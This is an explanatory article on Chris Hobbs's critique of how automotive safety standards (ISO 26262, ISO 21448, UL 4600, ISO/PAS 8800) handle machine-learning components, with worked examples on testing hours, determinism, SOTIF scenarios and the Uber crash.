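# Chris Hobbs on machine learning in ISO 26262, SOTIF, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

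## Chris Hobbs, the standards and the problem of learned software

Chris Hobbs is a software safety engineer in Ottawa, Canada, and the author of a textbook on writing software for machines that can hurt people. For about fifteen years he worked at QNX, a BlackBerry subsidiary whose operating system runs in cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices. His job was to make sure that the operating system met international safety standards. Those standards were developed around software that programmers write line by line. Cars now also contain machine-learning (ML) components, whose behaviour developers fit to example data. Hobbs's complaints about the older standards began with ordinary software, but they also apply directly to the question of how anyone could approve an ML component for use on the road.

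Hobbs considers any system that could harm a human or the environment to be safety-critical. In Embedded's *421: Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, a 2022 podcast interview, he gave two examples from outside the traditional industries. Newer soft-drink machines mix each drink to order, and caffeine is one of the ingredients, so a software error could poison a customer. A robot vacuum cleaner that fails to stop at the top of the stairs could fall and kill a child at the bottom.

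### Career and writings

Hobbs trained as a mathematical philosopher, but found few jobs in that field and went into programming. At QNX he worked in the group that develops the kernel, the core of the operating system. He also helped customers with their designs, including railway signalling, robots for hip surgery, undersea drill heads and self-driving cars. He left QNX's staff in February 2024 and has since worked as a consultant and as a visiting researcher at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. Two years before he left, he told Embedded that he had once asked a room of academics which of them taught safety-critical embedded programming, and only one, from Waterloo, raised a hand.

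Hobbs's textbook, *Embedded Software Development for Safety-Critical Systems*, grew out of a three-day QNX training course and has gone through three editions. The first (Hobbs, 2015) already had a section on "goal- and prescription-based standards", a distinction that much of his later criticism relies on. The publisher listed established standards as the targets of the second edition (2019): the general standard IEC 61508, the automotive standard ISO 26262, two railway standards and one for medical software. Its description of the third edition (2026) adds UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, which deal with automated driving or with artificial intelligence in vehicles. None of the third edition's twenty-one chapter titles mentions machine learning, and Hobbs made his most extended remarks on the subject in the 2022 interview.

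He also edits guidance for two working groups, one on assurance cases (structured arguments that a system has some property, such as safety) and one on complex systems. The complex systems group belongs to the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, and issued *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems v1* in 2025 and a second version in 2026. Both versions start from the premise that traditional techniques cannot adequately analyse systems whose behaviour can't be explained by inspecting their parts separately. The group signs these documents collectively, so they show what its members could agree on, which may differ from what Hobbs would write alone.

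Hobbs set out his own views mainly in four sources, spread over a decade. The first is a lecture he gave at Carleton University in Ottawa on 29 October 2015, which the local business newspaper OBJ covered and which he wrote up with Chris McPhee as *When Are Software Systems Safe Enough?* (2015). The second is a 2022 interview with Elecia White, an embedded-software engineer. It is the frankest source and the least precise, because Hobbs was speaking from memory, and it predates ISO/PAS 8800 by more than two years. The third is a set of SCSC papers. *The Safety Case as a Process Driver* (2024) describes a flight school's use of a safety case, while *Characteristics of Complex Systems* (2025) and *Complex Systems Guidance* (2025, with Mike Parsons) cover complex systems. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025), which the SCSC published in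 January 2026, comes closest to machine learning. The fourth source is the third edition of the textbook.

### The standards and their vocabulary

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both address it, and the rigour they require depends on an integrity level (SIL in IEC 61508, ASIL in ISO 26262). SIL 3, for example, corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours of continuous operation. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, covers harm that can occur when nothing has malfunctioned but the function itself is inadequate.

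The standards also differ in what they require of a developer. Prescriptive standards specify techniques and processes, while goal-based standards let the developer choose the techniques but require a convincing demonstration of safety, normally a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is sufficiently safe for a stated use.

| Standard | Edition at the end of 2024 | Scope | Kind | Question for the developer |
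|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second, 2010 | Electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry | Prescriptive | How rarely must this safety function fail, and did you use the techniques listed for that level? |
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Prescriptive | Could a malfunction hurt someone, and did you follow the process that controls that risk? |
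| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Road-vehicle functions, above all those that must sense and interpret their surroundings | Guidance, with a framework for the argument | Could the function hurt someone although every part works as designed? |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Autonomous products, chiefly self-driving vehicles | Goal-based | Can you convince an independent assessor that the product is acceptably safe? |
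| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Artificial intelligence in safety-related road-vehicle systems | Guidance | What harm could errors in the learned part cause, and what evidence shows that you have controlled it? |

PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO uses to publish a document before there is enough agreement for a full standard. The dates in the table will change. Hobbs told Embedded in 2022 that he expected a new IEC 61508 that year, twelve years after the last one, but none came. By the end of 2024 committees were revising both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, so a developer should check which edition is in force. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on functional safety and AI, is also on its way from outside the car industry. The complex-systems group heard a talk on it in May 2026, according to the meeting list of SCSC's *Safer Complex Systems Working Group (SCSWG)*.

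Even basic words change meaning from one standard to the next. In Hobbs's usage, an iceberg is a hazard, which is passive, and the risk is that a ship may run into it. Other standards would call the collision the hazard. A project begins by listing hazards and risks and deciding how to reduce each risk, and every such measure becomes a safety requirement. If the team decides to paint the iceberg yellow, "the iceberg must be yellow" becomes a requirement. Some risk remains because nobody can see yellow paint at night, and the developer has to argue that this residual risk is acceptable.

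### What makes an ML component different

The iceberg method depends on being able to write down the requirements. For a learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, engineers can do this only at the top level.

A car's designers can state in one line that the car must find every person on or near the road in time to stop. With conventional software, they would break that requirement into smaller ones until a programmer could turn each into code. Hobbs described to Embedded the table this produces, which might link safety requirement 1234 to a paragraph of the design document and then to lines 47 to 92 of a program module. Designers can't get far with this method for pedestrian detection, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a person. "An upright shape on two legs" leaves out a wheelchair user, a man bending to tie a shoe and a child half hidden by a parked car,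 and it includes the footballer on a bus advertisement. Each correction needs further corrections, with no natural stopping point.

Developers therefore collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and adjust the numbers inside a network until its output matches the marks. The marked images take the place of the missing specification, but they are only a sample and do not define what the component should do with a scene unlike any of them. No single number in the finished network corresponds to a requirement, so an assessor cannot find a line of code that deals with wheelchairs.

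Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the gap with traffic lights. Many hours of driving in the United States and Europe may make a developer highly confident that a car reacts correctly to them. Then the car encounters a Québec traffic light, which is horizontal and has square lamps, or follows a truck carrying traffic lights as cargo. The developer learns that the evidence was incomplete, even though the car has not changed.

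A component can also match its examples for the wrong reason. Hobbs told Embedded about a car company in southern Germany whose autonomous vehicles learned to drive a test track perfectly but could not get round an identical track built elsewhere. They had learned to steer by the advertising hoardings, turning right at one advertisement and left at another, and the second track had different advertisements. Nobody had written any rules for steering, including one to ignore the hoardings, and on the first track a car that followed the advertisements would have passed the same tests as one that followed the road. Hobbs said that he knew the people involved, but he named neither the company nor a published account, so the story illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

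A trained network without a complete specification is still usually a fixed calculation, so the same image, run through the same software on the same machine, should give the same answer each time. In the 2015 lecture, according to OBJ, Hobbs asked the audience to imagine a car that is 82 per cent certain that a small object ahead is a child, where swerving to either side could cause a collision. The 82 per cent is a score, and an identical image would produce it again. Hobbs then suggested that the car might have to make a random decision, since "nobody can blame you for a random decision", and the audience laughed uneasily. The randomness he suggested was in what the car does with the score, which is a separate design choice. Hobbs also holds that ordinary software fails randomly, so randomness does not set learned software apart.

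Some systems keep learning after release, so an assessor has to ask whether the product on the road is still the one that passed. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by freezing the network before sale and treating every later change as a new version. But the specification is still missing, even though the car that meets its first Québec traffic light may have exactly the same parameters as the car the assessor approved.

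### Safe enough, and useful

It is impossible to show that a component always does what it should if nobody can list everything it should do. Hobbs had given up on showing this for software in general well before machine learning entered the discussion. "A system cannot be safe", he told the Carleton audience in 2015; the question is whether it is safe enough. He took his definitions from ISO 26262, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. An engineer can estimate a risk, but whether it is unreasonable depends on the context and on what the standard calls "valid societal moral concepts".

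The lecture described three common ways of drawing that line:

- Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practical"), society rules some risks out altogether and accepts others as negligible, and for those in between the developer weighs the cost of each improvement against the harm it would prevent.
- Under GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), a new system must carry no more total risk than the equivalent system already in use.
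- Under MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality"), a new system may add no more than a set amount to the existing likelihood of accidental death, a baseline that differs between countries.

OBJ reported Hobbs's example of ALARP, in which a railway company sets a price on a human life and makes a safety improvement only if the lives saved are worth the expense. A self-driving car slightly safer than the average human driver might pass GAMAB but fail ALARP if its maker had left out a cheap improvement. All three tests, however lenient, need an estimate of the risk, and for a pedestrian detector that estimate depends on how well the test scenes represent the roads the car will drive on.

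In 2022, Hobbs told Embedded that building a safe product is trivially easy, because a car that doesn't move is safe, and so is an aircraft that never takes off. The danger arises when the product has to be useful. He therefore likes to think of the safety standards as "usefulness standards", since they allow engineers to take a safe system and make it useful. On this reading, certification permits some danger in return for a service, so an assessor has to weigh the two against each other.

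His later work qualifies the idea that a stationary machine is harmless. Hobbs and colleagues describe a train controller with an independent monitor that applies the brakes whenever the main computer issues an unsafe command. A train halted on the line by the monitor is a hazard, because another train that runs past its permitted limit may hit it, even though a train that never moved would meet all its own safety constraints. The designers therefore cannot rely on the brakes alone for safety and need the main computer to be dependable too.

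The 2015 lecture had drawn a related distinction between availability (whether a system gives an answer) and reliability (whether the answer is correct). Some systems are safer if they give no answer when in doubt, while for others a doubtful answer is better than none. A pedestrian detector at motorway speed cannot withhold an answer, because carrying on and braking are both answers. Its developers could make it detect almost every pedestrian by having the car brake for every shadow, but that would put the passengers and the driver behind at risk.

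## ISO 26262: prescribed techniques and the assumption of predictable software

ISO 26262 controls the risk from software mainly through the way developers build it. The worse the harm a malfunction could cause, the more rigorous the development has to be. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, use the term "safety assurance principle" for the idea that developers can reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level with enough rigour, without measuring how often the software fails. The principle holds only if developers can carry out the rigorous methods, and with an ML component they often can't.

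### From hazard to tested code

Hobbs described the process in *A Developer's View of ISO 26262*, an undated eeNews Europe article based on QNX's certification of its operating system to the first edition of the standard. A team lists hazardous events and rates each on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries), exposure from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table converts the ratings into an ASIL. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) reproduce it in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. When none of the three numbers is zero, the table is equivalent to adding them up, with a total of 10 giving ASIL D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B and 7 giving A. Anything lower gets no ASIL and needs only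 ordinary quality management.

If an automatic braking system fails to detect a pedestrian, the injuries could be fatal (S3), and people are often near the road (E4). If no driver is watching, nobody can step in (C3), so the ratings add up to 10 and the system needs ASIL D. An attentive driver who can normally brake in time lowers the last rating to C2 and the result to ASIL C.

A team can do this analysis for an ML component too, but it may miss some dangers. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) pointed out that the standard ties hazards to malfunctions, but a driver who trusts the automation too much and stops watching is in danger even if nothing malfunctions. They found fewer problems with the analysis of failures. Bad training data or a badly designed network can cause only one kind of failure, a wrong output for some input, and most ordinary software fails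 that way too.

The team then sets a safety goal for each hazard and breaks it down into requirements for the system, the software and each unit of code, checking each level against the one above. For a pedestrian detector, this process fails near the top level because nobody can write the detailed requirements. Salay and colleagues suggested a partial solution: developers specify the training data (for example, how many wheelchair users it must show, and in what light) and check the collected images against that specification. This gives some assurance about the images, but none about what the network does with a new one. Training doesn't count as a check either, because it fits the network to those same images.

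Under ISO 26262, developers divide a program into small components, each with a clear job, so that an assessor can understand them one at a time. A single network trained to turn camera images directly into steering commands has no such components. Any structure developers find inside it may change completely when they retrain it on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues therefore advised against encouraging this "end-to-end" use of ML and preferred to confine ML to individual components within a conventional design.

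An ML component can pass the coding and testing steps even though they reveal little about its behaviour. The coding rules include one entry and one exit point per function and no unconditional jumps. A programmer can easily follow them in the code that runs a network, but the behaviour that matters comes from the numbers learned in training. Hobbs reported that the standard also expects unit tests to achieve full branch coverage, meaning they exercise every outcome of every decision in the code. A typical network does nearly the same arithmetic for every image, so a few pictures could achieve full coverage without showing whether the network recognises a wheelchair user.

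Developers must also justify their confidence in every tool they use, from editors to compilers. QNX identified 21 tools for its operating system. For an ML component, the list would have to include the software that trains the network.

### Techniques for the assessor

Part 6 of the standard contains 16 tables that grade software methods as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in the first edition. A developer may leave out a recommended method, but must justify both the omission and whatever replaces it.

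In the eeNews Europe article, Hobbs distinguished between using a technique to convince yourself that the product is safe and using it to convince an auditor that you have met the standard. The tables are a useful checklist for the first purpose but become "the law" for the second. For QNX's own safety case, for example, the engineers needed a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) to convince themselves, but they added Goal Structuring Notation because the auditor preferred it.

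Hobbs was fairly mild about this at the time. He acknowledged the criticism that a team could design a system to meet ISO 26262 rather than to be safe, but he thought it was up to professional designers to avoid this. He also expected any team doing safety-critical work to use most of the recommended techniques anyway.

By 2022 Hobbs was blaming the standards themselves. He told Embedded that a standard takes 10 to 15 years to bring in, so one that prescribes techniques forces developers to use methods that are just as old. He said many of the people who write the standards did their own programming even earlier. They have in mind a single-threaded program (one sequence of instructions) that runs to completion on a single-core processor. A modern car computer runs many threads on several cores at once.

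QNX spent years arguing that one recommended technique was useless. Eventually arguing became more trouble than complying, so the company hired some students to apply the technique and could ask for it to be ticked off at the next certification. Hobbs called the exercise stupid. He didn't name the technique, so readers can't judge whether it was useless, but the story shows that justifying an omission, though permitted, can take more effort than complying.

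He did name Markov modelling, in which an engineer describes a system as a set of states, such as "working", "degraded" and "failed", and assigns a probability to each move from one state to another. The probabilities depend only on the current state, so the engineer can calculate how often the system will end up in "failed". Hobbs considered modern systems too irregular for the method to be of much use. He said his textbook covered it because the standards require it, and that he might drop it from the third edition, but Chapter 11 of that edition is still called "Markov Models".

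The complaint about delay fits IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010, better than ISO 26262, whose first two editions appeared about seven years apart. But ISO 26262 still has no life-cycle phases, test methods or safety requirements designed for ML, as CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, notes.

### Is any software deterministic?

Software is deterministic if the same input and starting state always produce the same result. Hobbs told Embedded that he agreed with a remark he had heard at a conference: "There is no such thing as deterministic software running on a modern processor." His reason was that modern chips come with at least 20 pages of errata (lists of known faults).

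The claim goes back to a 2011 QNX white paper, *Building Functional Safety into Complex Software Systems, Part I*, in which Hobbs used "deterministic" for a system whose every state and transition engineers can identify and test. Traditional certification relied on this kind of exhaustive testing. He gave the example of a lift controller for a three-storey building, which is simple enough to draw on one page. The controller has a fault that lets the lift carry a passenger up and down forever without opening its doors. A tester will find this fault only by thinking to check whether every ride ends.

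Real software is far harder to test. The same paper describes a machine in a furniture shop that opens and closes a kitchen drawer every two seconds. In one week it completes 302,400 cycles, equivalent to 118 years of use at seven openings a day. Hobbs then imagines 1,000 drawers that move around, where whether one may open depends on what the others are doing. Even if each drawer could only be open or shut, there would be about 10³⁰¹ combinations. He compares this to software with many threads, which he calls deterministic in theory, although in practice its states "might as well be infinite".

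The 2022 claim is stronger, because it denies that the same input reliably gives the same result. Ladkin (2024) was more cautious. In *Deterministic or not?*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, he said that critical software on a multicore processor can be deterministic if the processor is configured for it and the software is simple and carefully built, but he did not know whether it was reasonable to expect this in general. According to a colleague's notes that Paul Sherwood posted in the same discussion, more powerful processors are hard to predict because their designers use many techniques to improve average speed. One common technique is a cache, which keeps recently used data in fast memory, so the time an instruction takes may vary from one run to the next. In a program with several threads, a small delay can change which thread writes to shared memory first, and this can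 change the result. Hobbs's statement is therefore too sweeping for simple software on a suitable chip, but it is a reasonable warning about the computers that run pedestrian detectors.

Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, insist on separating "deterministic" from "predictable". The distinction matters for ML because a trained network is usually a fixed calculation, yet its developers cannot predict what it will do with every image. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. The developers of a multi-threaded program also face a huge number of possible cases, but they usually have a specification of what the program should do in each one.

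Learned errors also need a different defence from most processor faults. Hobbs told Embedded that most processor faults are "heisenbugs", which come and go, and that the last "bohrbug" (a repeatable fault) he could remember in a processor was the Pentium division error of the mid-1990s. Running the software again or adding a second processor of the same type is often enough to guard against heisenbugs. But a network that mistakes a particular wheelchair user for a litter bin will do so every time it receives that image, and so will an identical copy. Salay and colleagues instead recommended several pedestrian detectors with different models and training data, so that disagreement between them would reveal a possible error. The assumption of predictable software had already failed for ordinary programs, and ML adds errors that are repeatable but that nobody can list in advance.

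### Thirty million hours

Developers who can't test every case can still test a sample and estimate a failure rate. The SIL 3 target in IEC 61508, fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, gives an idea of how much testing this would take. Assume that failures occur independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in *t* hours is then e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, a developer needs a test so long that software failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving it:

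e^(−10⁻⁷ × t) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours.

One car running day and night would need about 3,400 years, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would need almost three and a half years. A single dangerous failure during that time would raise the required total to about 47 million hours.

This calculation is only an illustration, because ISO 26262 sets no such target for newly developed software. It does have an optional "proven in use" route for products with a history in the field. According to Hobbs's eeNews Europe article, an ASIL C system needs more than 120 million hours of use, or about 13,700 years, even at the standard's suggested confidence level of only 70 per cent. Hobbs preferred the term "confidence from use", since the route involves no proof.

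Hobbs also knew that the records could be unreliable. When he joined QNX, the company had carefully kept figures for hours of use and reported failures, but nobody knew what share of failures customers reported. A driver whose car radio freezes, for example, just turns it off and on again. Hobbs also asked whether a radio failure in every car in the world would count as one failure or a million.

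Even perfect records would help only if future use resembled past use. The German cars that steered by advertisements could have driven their first track for 30 million hours without a failure and still been unable to complete the second. Hobbs told that story when a listener asked how to assure the safety of software that nobody can fully audit, such as an ML algorithm. He called the question "to some extent, impossible to answer". Retraining the cars with new advertisements could also have made it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment because, as Salay and colleagues warned, retraining can produce a structurally different network.

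Hobbs called testing modern software "digital homeopathy" because it covers so little. He had made the same point more soberly in his 2015 lecture, citing the international software-testing standard, which treats testing as sampling because exhaustive testing is impossible. If he meant that testing can't prove software safe, the calculation supports him. But he still saw value in test and field data. He used QNX's failure records to estimate how reliable its operating system was, and the 2011 paper proposed statistical testing alongside strict processes and checks of the design.

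### Adapting the tables

In an undated announcement for a webinar by Hobbs, his employer, BlackBerry QNX, told designers facing ML and other new technologies that there was "nothing in the current standards to guide them". This overstates the problem. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that the first edition of ISO 26262 listed for individual software units and found that about 40 per cent did not apply to ML at all. For instance, one rule forbids using a variable name for more than one purpose, and a trained network has no variable names in that sense. Developers could use the rest directly or with changes. Tests at the boundary values of an input work however the component was made, and engineers can inject faults into a network by breaking its connections. However, most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged belonged to the lower ASILs.

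Salay and Czarnecki extended the analysis to all 83 methods the following year. They calculated what share of the verification methods (such as inspecting the design or code) and of the testing methods would still be usable if developers had no specification, or if nobody could interpret the implementation. They gave highly recommended methods double weight.

| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
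|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |
| Neither | At most 26% | At most 52% |

The last row follows from the other two, because a method that works despite both problems must also work despite either one alone. That row also best describes a pedestrian detector built from a neural network.

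The Waterloo researchers still thought that the standard could adapt. In 2017 they proposed partial specifications, such as a maximum pedestrian height of nine feet, which developers could use to filter out false detections. They also suggested a "safety envelope" that restricts the ML component to actions already known to be safe. Their most far-reaching proposal was to define requirements by their purpose. Instead of following a rule about variable names, a developer would have to use some accepted way of making the implementation clear. But this proposal supports much of Hobbs's case, because it would move a prescriptive standard towards a goal-based one.

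Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke (2024), in *A Systematic Approach to Enhancing ISO 26262*, kept closer to the existing format. Padma Iyenghar is a functional-safety consultant, and the other two work at CARIAD. They found that the standard has no life-cycle phases for ML, doesn't require properties such as robustness or the handling of uncertainty, and has too few suitable test methods. To fill these gaps, they added phases for preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. Each phase has defined inputs and outputs, and tables that match the desired properties to test methods. They took the methods from ISO/PAS 8800 and an ISO/IEC guide to testing AI. Iyenghar (2025) summarised the proposal in *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems*, written for the SCSC's newsletter.

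This would give developers and assessors something definite to work with, but so far it covers only ASIL A and B, and the braking system in the earlier example needs ASIL C or D. The researchers also chose the properties and the source standards by expert judgment, so the new tables could become outdated just as the old ones did. Iyenghar lists non-determinism among the special problems of ML, but Hobbs holds that ordinary software has it too. If he is right, new phases for the ML component would not address non-determinism in the rest of the car's software.

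Hobbs sees some value in lists of techniques. As a consultant, he visited medical start-ups whose founders knew medicine but had inherited software from students who had left years before. He told Embedded that although he dislikes prescriptive standards, such companies could use them as a guide to building a system. The standards might be a little out of date, he said, but were "certainly better than nothing". A team that can train networks but has never shipped a safety-critical product is in much the same position, and tables like Iyenghar's would at least give it a starting point.

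## SOTIF: harm when nothing has failed

ISO 26262 is of little help when a car injures someone even though every part works as designed. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers those cases. It had been out for only a month when Embedded asked Hobbs why critical systems still failed so often. He partly blamed poor safety culture, then turned to SOTIF.

### How ISO 21448 works

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) traces harm to a functional insufficiency combined with a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is a design weakness, either a gap in the specification or a part that cannot perform well enough. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that exposes it. For example, a camera that low sun can blind is safe at midday, and low sun may do no harm if the car also has a good radar. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, as Ansys'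 *What is SOTIF?* explains, so it includes drivers who trust the system too much, whom ISO 26262 can miss.

Developers then think of all possible driving scenarios as falling into four classes:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Change the design or restrict the function, then test the result | Confirm that the function copes |
| **Unknown** | Search for these scenarios, for instance by road driving and simulation | No harm results, but nobody has checked |

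The aim is to shrink both hazardous classes until the remaining risk is acceptable. If a team discovers that low sun blinds its camera, the scenario moves from unknown to known. If the team adds a radar and shows that the car now brakes in time, the scenario is no longer hazardous. Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards* describes the same division in an earlier draft, with verification for known situations and validation for unknown ones. Finally, the developer evaluates the remaining risk, decides whether to release the function, and monitors the cars on the road for new problems.

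Guidance specific to ML appears only in an informative annex, which adds no requirements. Its advice is mainly about training before release and flaws in the data, such as missing rare cases or accidental correlations that a network might learn. The German cars that steered by advertisements fit this description quite well. But a developer who follows the advice still cannot prove that the data include every triggering condition.

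### A child on a skateboard

Hobbs explained SOTIF to Embedded with an example he made up. An autonomous car is travelling along a road with a human-driven car close behind it, and a child on a skateboard is coming down a hill towards the road.

1. The camera captures the child.
2. The recognition software identifies a child with 87 per cent probability. It could also be a dog or a blowing paper bag.
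3. The car correctly measures the object's speed as 15 km/h.
4. The decision software applies a rule that children travel at 15 km/h only on bicycles. There is no bicycle, so it rejects "child" and settles on "paper bag".
5. Braking hard might injure someone in the car behind, and hitting a paper bag would hurt nobody, so the car does not brake.

BlackBerry QNX's *Ten Principles for Building Safe Embedded Software Systems*, a company paper with no named author, has a version with a dog instead of the bag and a speed of 22 km/h.

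The recogniser, which is the part most likely to be an ML component, was right. The fatal step was the plausibility rule. A programmer could have written that rule in one line and taken it through the whole ISO 26262 process, with a requirement behind it and a unit test showing that it works. In ISO 21448 terms, the rule is the functional insufficiency and the skateboard is the triggering condition. A much better recogniser would not have saved the child, so the example exposes a gap that affects ordinary software as well as ML.

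Elecia White, the interviewer, objected that the car shouldn't simply ignore its own identification of a child. A calculation supports her. Suppose that the other 13 per cent is all paper bag, that 1 per cent of children without bicycles move at 15 km/h, and that 20 per cent of blowing bags do. These figures are invented for illustration. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a child, given the speed:

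(0.87 × 0.01) ÷ (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.20) ≈ 0.25.

A one-in-four chance of hitting a child is enough reason to brake, but Hobbs's imaginary car treated it as zero. Weighing the evidence is therefore safer than using a rule that vetoes outright, as long as the developers allow for being wrong. A team that had never thought of skateboards might have set the 1 per cent to zero, and the calculation would then have given the same answer as the rule.

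### How often does nothing fail?

Hobbs told Embedded about a study, "particularly in the medical world", which found that 93 per cent of dangerous situations arose when nothing had failed. Later in the interview he applied the figure generally, saying that failures cause 7 per cent of dangerous situations and that SOTIF is "supposed to handle" the rest. He did not name the study or its authors, and web searches for the figure do not find it.

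Even if the number is right, it may not carry over to cars. Hobbs said that about half of hospital devices have keypads laid out like a telephone and the rest like a calculator, and that a nurse may use 20 of them in a day, which makes mistakes easy. If the nurse types the wrong dose, the device has still worked as designed. Such mistakes could easily make up most of the cases in a medical study, but a self-driving car has no equivalent operator. The percentage also depends on whether the researchers counted a bad design as a failure.

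The general point that accidents often happen without a failure has better support. STPA, a hazard-analysis method based on systems theory, looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. According to the *STPA Primer*, it finds more causes than traditional methods, and many of them involve no failure. Hobbs retold a story from Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, about a US military aircraft carrying a real missile and a dummy. The pilot tried to fire the dummy at another US aircraft for practice. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the control software, which was designed to choose the better-placed missile, launched the real one. The target's pilot survived. The pilot who fired and the software had both acted correctly by their own rules, and no ML was involved.

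### The Uber crash

Hobbs also gave a real example, the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. In his account to Embedded, the developers had first programmed the car to stop for anything it did not recognise. It stopped every ten minutes, so they gave it a list of things to stop for instead. The list included a woman riding a bicycle but not a woman pushing one.

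The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, and explained it differently in its 2019 report. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, the software discarded its record of her previous movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software recognised the danger about 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause needless emergency manoeuvres.

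Hobbs was right that the designers had failed to anticipate a situation and had traded off caution against false alarms. But the fatal weakness lay partly in how the classifier and the tracking software worked together, not simply in the lack of an entry for "woman pushing a bicycle". A change of label would have mattered much less if the tracker had kept the woman's earlier positions.

The investigators' finding of probable cause also focused on the human operator, who was looking at her phone instead of the road. They criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and doing too little to stop operators from becoming complacent. ISO 21448 would treat an inattentive operator as foreseeable misuse, which a team should plan for along with the limits of the sensors.

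### Accidental systems

Designers can at least examine the connection between a classifier and a tracker, because they put it there. Hobbs told Embedded about a ship's radar that depended on GPS without anyone knowing. In a 2010 study, he said, researchers sailed a large ship into a part of the North Sea where they were jamming GPS. As expected, the ship's reported position jumped around, from Ireland to Norway. But the radar failed too. Its manufacturer insisted that it did not use GPS, but a component supplier had used GPS for timing, without knowing that the component would end up in a radar.

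Hobbs called this an accidental system, a system with dependencies that none of its builders knew about or intended. The term was not his own. The software engineer Martyn Thomas, in *Global Navigation Satellite Systems*, applied it to the many apparently separate services that would all fail if they lost the satellite signal. Tech Design Forum's *Near misses don't teach the right lessons* quotes him as saying he picked it up from a National Academy of Sciences meeting. In a later talk, Thomas warned that losing the signal could disable both a main system and its backup.

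The published record supports only part of Hobbs's story. The General Lighthouse Authorities, which maintain navigation aids around the UK and Ireland, ran jamming trials off Flamborough Head in April 2008 and off Newcastle in December 2009. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Navigation Space Systems* (2011) lists the equipment that set off alarms in the first trial, and radar is not on the list. Engineers from the authorities wrote in *Port Technology International* (2010) that jamming does not affect radar directly. It can still make the display confusing, because many radar screens also show the GPS positions that ships broadcast, and one vessel may then appear in two places.

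On the other hand, David Last's *Satellite Navigation* (2011) includes radar among the bridge systems that failed one by one in the second trial. Grant, Williams and Ward's *The Potential effects of GPS Jamming on Marine Navigation* (2013) lists radar as raising an alarm when GPS was lost. None of these accounts mentions a hidden timing component, but one is plausible. Ships use GPS to regulate radar equipment, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). Yachting Monthly gives the example of Navtex, an old radio service for weather warnings. Premium Navtex receivers stop working under jamming because the manufacturers added satellite navigation, which the service doesn't need.

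Hobbs counted the radar as a SOTIF case because every part worked as its maker had designed it. The crew had lost their radar and might well have called that a failure. Whether something has "failed" depends on whether one looks at the component or the whole system, which is one reason to be wary of figures like 93 per cent.

A car could acquire a hidden dependency in a similar way. An ML component might estimate how wet the windscreen is and control only the wipers. Another team might later feed that estimate into the software that decides how early to brake. The wiper team could then retrain its component without knowing that the brakes depend on it. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that safety evaluations have traditionally left out components that need only ordinary quality management, although AI components in that category can contribute to SOTIF hazards.

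### Intellectual debt

The radar maker could have found the GPS dependency by asking every supplier, but with an ML component there may be nobody to ask. Hobbs used Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for relying on something that works without knowing why. His example was aspirin, which people took for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. Until then, doctors knew it relieved pain but could not predict how it would interact with another drug.

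His main worry about ML follows from this. A developer may have good evidence that each of two learned subsystems works, yet be unable to predict what they will do together. Suppose one network draws a box around each pedestrian and a second uses the boxes to predict where the person will walk. The developers retrain the first network, which now finds more people but draws slightly larger boxes when they are partly hidden. The second network learned from the old boxes, in which a growing box meant someone was approaching. Although each network could still pass its own tests, the second may now predict that a person standing behind a parked car is about to step out, or make the opposite mistake when the box shrinks again.

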